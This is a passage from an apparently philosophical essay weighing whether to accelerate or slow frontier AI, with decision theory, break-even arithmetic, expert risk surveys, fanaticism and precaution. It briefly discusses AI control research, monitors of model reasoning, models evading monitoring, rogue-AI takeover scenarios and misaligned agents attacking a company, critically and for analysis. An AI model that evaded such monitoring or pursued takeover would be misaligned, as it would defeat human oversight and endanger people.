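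Mogensen's own application is hard to accept. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for less than $4,500, by a 2018 estimate. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good doesn't have to prefer the second charity, because the indirect effects matter more than the direct ones and could be good or bad. He presents this as a challenge for people who rank charities, and he doesn't claim it is unanswerable. Some readers will take the result as a reason to reject the maximality rule or the wide range of credences.

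The rule also permits some options that are never the best. Suppose the engineer's managers propose a compromise that would use half the saving and lose 1 unit of value to administration. Its expected value is 10p − 6. At every value of p, at least one of the alternatives, using the whole saving or withholding it, would be better. But the compromise beats withholding when p is 0.8 and beats full use when p is 0.2. The rule allows it because neither alternative is better across the whole range. Mogensen discusses a stricter rule that requires an option to be best on at least one credence, which would exclude the compromise.

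Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that rational people should not have ranges of credences. Suppose someone offers the engineer two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if faster progress is bad and loses $10 if it is good. The second pays $15 if it is good and loses $10 if it is bad. Each bet has an expected value between −$5 and $10 on her range, so she may refuse each of them. But taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish.

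A defender of ranges can reply that she should judge the two bets as a single plan. That seems right, and it applies outside gambling too. An engineer who speeds up AI at work and gives part of her salary to a campaign to slow it down may be able to defend each choice separately, but the two together may achieve very little.

### The argument from unawareness

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people are unaware of many possible outcomes, in addition to being unsure of the probabilities. To prefer one act for everyone's good, a person would need some reason to expect that a far better-informed version of themselves would prefer it. But people can think about the long run only in broad categories, such as "AI takes over", which cover futures of very different value. The possibilities they know of may also be a biased sample, since people tend to notice ideas that interest them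 or that their friends discuss. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone, across all time, gives no reason to prefer any act over another.

He illustrates this with AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. In one version, the research makes a future under rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. It makes a future under benevolent humans 1 point more likely and one under malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and the remaining 0.9 points go to outcomes worth 0. If the rogue AI future is worth 0.7, the benevolent one 2 and the malevolent one −0.2, the expected change in value is

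−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = 0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total falls to −0.0122, and the research does harm.

This reversal depends on taking seriously the idea that a future under rogue AI could be better than one under well-meaning people. Most people would reject that idea, and if the rogue AI future is worth 0, both totals are positive. But DiGiovanni can reverse the sign in other ways, for example by supposing that better control methods make a takeover more likely by making companies complacent.

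In 2026, some people discussing the argument still defended acting on a best guess. One reasoned that if DiGiovanni is right, no act is better than any other, so following a best guess loses nothing, and if he is wrong, the best guess was worth following. But impartial concern for the long run isn't the only thing that matters. DiGiovanni thinks that honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about the long run. If an engineer's best guess is that faster AI is good, but acting on it would mean hiding a failed safety test, then honesty is a reason not to follow the guess, even if DiGiovanni is right.

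Others argue that human judgment about large questions is probably a little better than chance, which would be enough to favor one side. DiGiovanni answers that success at forecasting the next few years may not carry over to the next few thousand, and that bias could make people's judgment worse than chance. Another objection is that ordinary decisions also involve vague categories and unimagined outcomes, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about ordinary decisions. He answers that we understand ordinary problems much better and have a better record with them.

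DiGiovanni's answers are strongest about the far future. Whether another six months would help researchers find flaws in a particular model is a much more ordinary question, and people can learn from the results. Someone who cares mainly about whether people alive today survive the next few decades is therefore less clueless than someone who wants to maximize value across all time. Most public debate about the pace of AI concerns those decades.

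### What extra time could buy

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known recent case for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability rises so that safety work can keep up. In his September 2026 essay, he says that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of that year could not deceive people effectively or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent them on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants to use the technology.

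If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it happens and who uses it. A one-year delay after researchers have a dangerous model to study may do as much good as a delay of several years before then. A delay also does less good if a lab moves the idle staff and chips to its next product. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators inside each company to confirm that developers take enough time to make their models safe.

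*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and offers a much smaller step as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. He now thinks he should have written 85. Even if six more generations of Claude models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the danger, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter because the lab could do other research while it waited.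 Anyone persuaded by Amodei's argument that an extra year or two is valuable has reason to ask for much more than 14 days.

### What delay could cost

Delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine might cure. This concerns Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

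Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the labor-automation company Mechanize, argues for faster progress because people would die during a delay. These people already exist, and he thinks their interests should weigh heavily. The standard reply is that extinction would also prevent the lives of a vast number of future people. Barnett doubts this is decisive, because AIs that replaced humanity might build a large civilization of their own, with lives that also matter. His answer will persuade only people who think such AIs could have good lives, and it does little to address the harm to the humans they replaced.

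In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers the interests of existing people. He compares old age and disease to a condition that is fatal if untreated, and building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for it. In a simple version of his calculation, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 if it arrives and goes well. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

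That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it does not show that anyone should hurry. If waiting a few years would make the surgery much safer, a patient who isn't about to die should wait. In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to move quickly until developers have a system close to superintelligence, then pause briefly to make it safe before using it fully. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. The main weakness of the surgery comparison is that nobody could opt out of the risks of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation.

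Competition is another argument against restraint. Amodei's main reason for refusing to stop is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Similarly, if the engineer in case B works for the most careful lab and slows it down, a less careful company may take the lead. Amodei thinks a leading company can push its competitors toward safer practices, but he admits that staying ahead also accelerates the field. His essays could therefore be used to defend the engineer whether she uses the saving or holds it back.

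Another worry is algorithmic overhang, a backlog of efficiency gains that developers have found but not used. If they apply the backlog all at once, capability may jump faster than anyone can adapt, whereas steady progress would give society at least some warning. This argument is stronger against a lab that keeps researching but postpones using the results than against one that does less research, because savings nobody has found don't add to the backlog. An engineer who finds a saving and keeps quiet adds to it slightly.

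### Proposals to cap loss and slow algorithmic research

Agreed limits could slow every lab at once, which would partly address the worry about rivals. In November 2026, Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, the loss would fall through that range in about seven weeks, so developers would have to agree on a limit quickly.

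A limit on loss needs a measure that works for every company. Models from different labs split text into tokens of different lengths, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.4. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss per token is 1.4. The second splits the word into two tokens, so its average is 0.7 and it seems far closer to the limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test.

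Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues describe a capable model trained never to write the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite and no limit would apply to it. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but a developer might get a similar result from an unusual choice of training data, and it would be hard to prove the choice was deliberate.

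Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a limit on loss alone has drawbacks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, one is that companies could easily make their loss look worse. Another is that loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

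The remaining drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and he says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica also notes Anthropic's warning that labs could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train.

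Data on open-weight models suggest how much progress would continue under a cap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov regards this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve. Labs that could no longer improve pretraining would probably spend more on everything else. He also isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

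Overhang could undo even this delay. Suppose a strict cap on capability lasts 12 months while labs keep improving their algorithms in private. When it ends, they use the backlog of improvements to return to the original trend by month 15, making 15 months of progress in three, five times the usual speed. A dangerous capability originally due in month 10 then arrives in month 14, four months late, while one due in month 20 isn't delayed at all.

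Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They think overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the harm from faster progress afterward outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They support Pachocki's proposal despite its faults, and would support it much more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms. If that limit halved the pace of research during the 12 months, labs would return to a trend about six months behind the old one, and the capability due in month 20 would arrive around month 26.

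Under a cap on loss, the engineer's lab in case B could use her 1% saving to train the permitted model more cheaply, or keep the saving until the cap changed. Under a limit on algorithmic research, the lab might have promised not to do her project at all.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the more basic objection that the industry should not be setting its own limits. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing would either earn AI salaries paid by the industry's funders or earn far less than the people around them and eventually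 apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the arrangement would look more like Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

This is a strong objection to trusting voluntary promises, but it doesn't show that slower progress would be bad. Karpf himself thinks the current race is likely to produce the worst outcomes and wants governments to control it. An engineer who hears that her company is "pacing" should ask who checks this and what happens if the company breaks its promise.

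### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show how much safety a delay has to buy. Let N be the number of people alive and D the number who die each year. Suppose that each year of delay lowers the probability of human extinction by d, and that each year by which powerful AI arrives earlier averts a fraction f of one year's deaths. A delay of t years then prevents d × N × t expected deaths from extinction and allows f × D × t deaths that AI would have averted. The two are equal when

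d = f × D / N

With 60 million deaths a year, 8 billion people and f = 0.1, d is 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points. Slower progress saves lives on balance if a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than that, and faster progress does if the reduction is smaller.

The length of the delay, t, cancels out, so the break-even is the same for 75 minutes as for a year. An engineer therefore can't argue that her improvement is too small for the direction to matter. Its size only determines how much is at stake. If d is 0.1 points, a year's delay prevents 8 million expected deaths and allows 6 million, a net saving of 2 million lives. A delay of 7.5 hours saves about 1,700.

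The cancellation assumes that both effects are proportional to time. This is reasonable on average for very short delays, but a few extra hours don't improve safety if they all come before researchers have a model worth studying.

Slow spread of new treatments doesn't by itself make f small, because f depends on how many deaths AI medicine can eventually prevent. Suppose it eventually averts 40% of deaths, with the share rising by 10 points a year for four years. Starting the process a year earlier averts an extra 10% of deaths in each of those four years, which adds up to 40% of one year's deaths. So f is 0.4, and the break-even is 0.3 points. If AI eventually prevents nearly all deaths, as in Bostrom's example, the break-even is about 0.75 points.

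To judge whether a year's delay would reach the break-even, we can write d as the total risk of extinction from AI multiplied by the share of that risk that a year of safety work removes. If the total risk is 10%, roughly the level that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has warned of, and f is 0.1, a year of work has to remove only 0.75% of the risk. If the total risk is 1% and f is still 0.1, it has to remove 7.5%. If the total risk is 1% and f is 1, it has to remove 75%, which is hard to believe of a single year.

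The break-even also depends on whether we count deaths or years of life lost. Extinction would kill people of all ages, while most of the people who die in an ordinary year are old. If each averted death adds 10 years of life and each person would lose 40 in an extinction, counting life-years divides the break-even by four. But if powerful AI would let everyone live for many centuries, each person it saves would gain about as many years as each person would lose in an extinction, so both ways of counting would give about the same break-even.

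Counting future people makes a much larger difference. If extinction would also prevent 100 times as many future lives as there are people today, and each life counts equally, the break-even falls by a factor of 101.

| What counts | Break-even fall in extinction risk per year of delay |
|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive, f = 0.1 | 0.075 points |
| Lives of people now alive, f = 1 | 0.75 points |
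| Life-years, f = 0.1, with 10 years gained per averted death and 40 lost per person in extinction | 0.019 points |
| Present lives and 100 times as many future lives, f = 0.1 | 0.0007 points |

Bostrom's own work shows how much depends on whose lives are counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his 2026 paper, he counts only existing people, and the best delay is short in many of his models.

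Finally, d can be negative. A delay at one careful lab might let a careless rival take the lead, and any delay leaves more time for a nuclear war or a pandemic that AI could have helped to prevent. Suppose an agreed slowdown would lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points a year, but the same slowdown at one lab alone would also raise it by 0.3 points by changing who leads. Slowing down alone would then raise the risk by 0.1 points a year, so d would be −0.1 and no value of f could justify it. An engineer who believed these numbers could consistently campaign for the agreement and keep making her lab's training cheaper until it took effect. She should be careful about believing them, though, because they give her a reason to keep her job.

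If her range for d runs from −0.1 to 0.5 points, it includes the break-even value of 0.075, so the maximality rule permits her either to use the saving or to hold it back. Evidence could narrow that range. Low values of d for an agreed slowdown would become harder to defend if researchers found that a few months with a new model regularly exposed serious flaws that they could then fix, and high values would become harder to defend if the extra months mostly produced more capable models.

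## How much weight a small or disputed chance of catastrophe deserves

The engineer in case B, whose change saves 1% of pretraining compute at a frontier lab, has two easily confused probabilities to consider. One is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The other is the probability that her change causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Experts disagree about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but most of their estimates for this century are at least a few percent. The chance that her change makes the difference is tiny on almost any assumptions.

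Suppose, as a rough estimate, that losing a year of safety work raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that her change brings the frontier forward by 7.5 hours. The chance that her change causes extinction is then 0.001 × 7.5/8,760, or a little under one in a million. At 75 minutes, the chance is about one in 7 million. Both figures assume that faster progress is more dangerous, which is disputed.

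An engineer who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and takes that to be the risk of using her change, overestimates the risk by a factor of more than 100,000. She would also be wrong to conclude, from a one-in-a-million risk for her own change, that nobody needs to worry about AI.

### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

The estimate that got the most attention in 2026 was Evan Hubinger's personal judgment, posted on social media, that the chance of human extinction within a decade is more than 10%. He added, as Nolan reports, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% and that Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters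 that most people survive.

Axios also points out that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while everyone else hears it as something like a plane's failure rate. Engineers can calculate that rate from past flights, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Hubinger's figure therefore sums up his view of the arguments, and new arguments could reasonably change it a lot.

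In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean is much higher because some gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly reworded version of this question before the event began. Their average was probably this high in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

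Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for machines taking over human work moved by more than 69 years when the question described the change as the full automation of labor.

The newest large survey is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and is described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and 10% if AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives society less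 time to adapt.

These answers support the worry about speed but don't prove it, since a world with rapid progress might also differ from a slow one in other ways. The experts also don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to prevent many other catastrophes, which bears on the argument that delay leaves more time for a nuclear war or a pandemic that AI could have prevented. In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow world, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This is only a rough check, because medians don't combine exactly.

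Saeri, Graham and colleagues report much higher numbers over a much shorter period in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy.

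The panel also gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 89% likely. That figure is too high because the categories overlap heavily, so such estimates shouldn't be combined this way. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

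| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts, rapid progress | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
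| Saeri and colleagues' panel | A million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | By late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

Developers also assess the danger from their existing models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that even if it had, safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe. The company rated the risk from misalignment "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

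Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. In a more thorough assessment in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

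These reviews don't contradict Hubinger, because he was talking about the models of the next ten years, which will be more capable. If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low today, each gain in capability removes a little of that protection.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If the engineer in case B trusts that figure, it seems to outweigh almost anything else about her change. But many philosophers distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because the same arithmetic can support absurd choices.

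Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known example in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $5 and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers to kill a vast number of people, say 10³⁰. Suppose the victim thinks the threat has a one in 10²⁰ chance of being real. Refusing then results in 10¹⁰ expected deaths, more than the world's population, so the victim should pay. If the victim lowers the probability, the mugger can threaten more people.

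*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that giving up expected value would not remove the problem. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each one seems worth making. After 693 exchanges, the ticket is as likely to fail as to work. After 50,000, its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

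Any theory of how to value gambles has to accept one of three unattractive positions:

- Recklessness: however good a certain prize is, and however tiny a probability, there is some finite prize so large that a gamble on it with that probability is better.
- Timidity: there are cases where no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

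Other philosophers call recklessness, or something very close to it, fanaticism. Maximizing expected value leads to recklessness unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. A limit may be plausible for one person's life, if the millionth happy year adds less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find it harder to believe in a limit on how bad an outcome can be, since an extra year of suffering seems as bad as the one before. Such a limit would also mean that once a disaster was large enough, killing another million people would hardly make it worse.

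Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. One of his arguments resembles the devil's offers: anyone who rejects fanaticism must at some point be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. Another, which he calls the Egyptology Objection, applies if we avoid fanaticism by limiting how much the total value of the world's history can count. Whether a gamble is worth taking then depends on how close that total already is to the limit, and so on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which should not matter to an engineer deciding what to do with a kernel.

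The Indology Objection goes further. Someone who rejects fanaticism might have to turn down the gamble before studying ancient India, even though she knows she would prefer it whatever she learned. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) later defended the Egyptology argument against two critics.

There may be a middle position. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) shows that a blanket rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three modest principles, including that preferences should not be circular and that any outcome could be better or worse. But he does not think this forces people to be fanatics, because they could have no settled preference between some long shots and some certain goods, much as the maximality rule permits either choice when the direction of an effect is unclear.

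The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is less worried by the problem. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can do without the theory when it gives bad results, as they did for most of history. This advice is sensible for the devil's 50,000th offer but less helpful in case B, where people disagree about whether the result is bad.

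I would not call case B a Pascal's mugging. The 8,000 expected deaths are the world's present population multiplied by a probability of about one in a million. Most people take precautions against much smaller chances, such as wearing a seat belt on a ten-mile drive in the United States, where the risk of dying is roughly one in ten million. The mugger also has no evidence for his magic, whereas misaligned agents have already attacked a company. The weak point in case B is the assumption that a lost year of safety work adds 0.1 points of risk, which may be wrong by a large factor or even have the wrong sign.

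Fanaticism becomes a danger when the engineer also counts everyone who might ever live. Suppose there could be 10³⁰ future people, and the hospital scheduling model in case A has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of hastening extinction, perhaps because it earns a cloud provider a little money. The expected loss is 10¹⁵ lives, which would outweigh every patient the model could help. The obvious difference between cases A and B would then have no practical importance. Nobody could justify choosing one in 10¹⁵ over a figure ten times larger or smaller, so I think an engineer who reaches such a result should distrust the calculation before the hospital.

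### Thresholds for ignoring a risk

A simpler answer to the mugger is to ignore his threat because it is so unlikely to be true. This answer uses a de minimis threshold, a probability so low that a decision-maker may treat it as zero. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities, and Bradley Monton named the idea "Nicolausian discounting" after him in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019).

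Nicholas Smith had defended a similar rule in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). He argued that no practical task demands infinite precision. A carpenter can cut a shelf to the nearest millimeter without making a mistake, and likewise every decision has some level of probability low enough to ignore. Monton instead argues that people have only one life and do not have to spend it chasing outcomes that will almost certainly never happen.

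Neither argument determines where the threshold should be. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because he thought that was about the chance of a healthy man of 56 dying in the next 24 hours, and such a man does not worry about it. Monton suggested about one in 2 quadrillion for himself, a figure 200 billion times smaller. With a chance of one in a million, the engineer in case B could ignore her effect by Buffon's threshold but not by Monton's.

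The main difficulty is that small risks add up. If 10,000 engineers each make a change with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about one in a hundred. Each engineer ignores almost nothing, but together they ignore 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction. Parfit, who also devised the harmless torturers, made this point about nuclear engineers. If each part of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day, and there are a thousand reactors with a thousand such parts each, we should expect one disaster a day.

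Dividing a risk into short periods creates the same problem. A 1% annual risk of extinction is a daily risk of about one in 36,500. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would always ignore the risk.

A defender of thresholds can answer that they apply to the total probability of an outcome. If the total risk of extinction is 10%, it is far above any sensible threshold. The engineer is comparing a risk of 10% with one of 10.0001%, and she may not round either to zero, so the difference counts in full. This avoids the problem of adding up, but she can't use the threshold to excuse her change. Under other versions of the rule, people should ignore improbable states of the world. Those versions would excuse her, because the fate of the world is very unlikely to depend on her change, but they would also excuse the other 9,999 engineers.

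A threshold is more defensible when it applies to the whole group of changes. Suppose a lab makes 10,000 changes a year and will accept a total added risk of one in 100,000. The average change may then add only one in a billion, and the change in case B adds nearly a thousand times that. But nobody can measure so small a risk for a single code change, so in practice the lab would have to assess many changes at once, for example by testing the resulting model.

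### The precautionary principle

We could guard against a harm before we have a reliable estimate of its probability, rather than treating a doubtful probability as zero. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for this. Vague versions can justify almost anything, so philosophers have tried to state exactly when precaution makes sense.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. As a general rule it is far too cautious, since nobody who followed it would ever cross a road. Gardiner borrowed three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls to say when it is reasonable:

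1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to give little weight to the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the mugger's magic. This requirement also excludes case A, since a hospital scheduling model could not realistically cause a global disaster.

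For humanity's choice about how fast to develop AI, the first condition is at least partly met, because the estimates vary widely and rest on judgment, although they carry some information. The third condition is also met if extinction is a realistic result of racing ahead. The second is doubtful. A person dying of a disease that AI might cure has a great deal to gain from faster progress, and is unlikely to agree that the gains matter little.

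The conditions for using maximin do not fit the engineer's own choice well. Maximin is attractive when the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but if she withholds her change, her lab and its rivals carry on, and the worst outcome is still extinction. Maximin therefore does not clearly favor either of her options, though it may still favor an agreement among all the labs.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, raised a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks of their own. A country that closes its nuclear plants, for example, may burn more coal. A strict precautionary principle would therefore forbid every option, including doing nothing. It would forbid AI labs from racing, since that could be catastrophic, and from slowing down, since that could let a careless rival lead or delay a cure. Sunstein still defended a narrower precautionary principle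 for catastrophic risks.

Daniel Steel tried to answer this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He thinks a usable version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it we need, and what to do in response. The response should also be proportional to the threat, which for Steel requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means the version we use to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that among the precautions that pass this test, we should prefer those that cost less or do less damage.

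For example, the rule "if there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause human extinction, restrict that activity" supports restricting an all-out race to build superintelligence, given what researchers have seen misaligned agents do. It would not support asking the most careful lab to stop alone if it is also scientifically plausible that this could cause extinction by putting a careless lab in the lead. An agreed slowdown with outside inspection is more likely to pass this test, because no lab would gain the lead by it. Efficiency would then favor the least burdensome version that works, such as longer testing before each new model, over a permanent ban.

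The result changes if a lower level of harm triggers the rule. Suppose it applies to anything that could plausibly cause a million deaths. If AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths, so the agreed slowdown would also fail the consistency test. Supporters of slowing AI therefore have a reason to choose the higher level of harm, and opponents have a reason to choose the lower one. Steel's requirements don't determine which level is right, but they do rule out using one level for AI and another for the precautions.

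This answers Sunstein's objection to precaution in general, but most of the practical disagreement remains, because people still have to decide which paths to disaster are plausible enough to count.

### The complaint that the risks are speculative

Some critics think that catastrophic AI risk is too speculative to guide anyone's conduct. Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology in the 2000s. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann complained that writers on its ethics would say "if" a technology became possible, then discuss the consequences as though it were already on its way. If a disaster requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of happening once the previous ones have, its probability is about 8%, but an author who takes each step for granted treats it as certain. Nordmann is right that this is a mistake, but correcting it still leaves an 8% chance of disaster, which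 is high enough to be worth discussing.

Critics also object on moral grounds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the view that preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from harms AI already does, including discrimination and violations of privacy. Others say that predictions of AI's enormous power, even frightening ones, help AI companies advertise.

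In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) defends thinking about future technology, within limits, but accepts that the field has a poor record. Some writers expected fake content from language models to destroy democratic institutions, and others expected targeted advertising to give companies control of people's minds. He thinks they relied too much on what the technology could do and gave too little attention to the people and institutions that would use it. He makes the same criticism of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of the world it arrived in.

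Lazar's solution is to stay within what he calls the technological horizon, the possible futures we can reasonably understand from what we know about current AI and society. Within it, an ethicist can look for particular hazards and say what would make them more or less likely, without having to predict how everything will turn out. Lazar thinks this approach has worked before. Researchers warned early that careless machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and he credits them with keeping the harm smaller than people had feared. That is plausible, though nobody can know how much harm there would have been without the warnings.

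Lazar also rejects the complaint that concern about future risks distracts from present ones. He argues that whether it does is a factual question, and that the future risks might turn out to be more serious. He seems right about public debate, but one engineer's attention is limited. If the team in case C spent a week estimating its assistant's effect on human extinction, it would have a week less to find out whether the assistant misleads its users.

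It is less clear which catastrophic risks fall within the horizon. Lazar thinks the horizon probably includes transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society. He expects the same companies to build it in much the same way as today's models, in a world broadly similar to ours. Someone who expects a completely new kind of system, or a very different society by the time it arrives, has less reason to trust forecasts made now.

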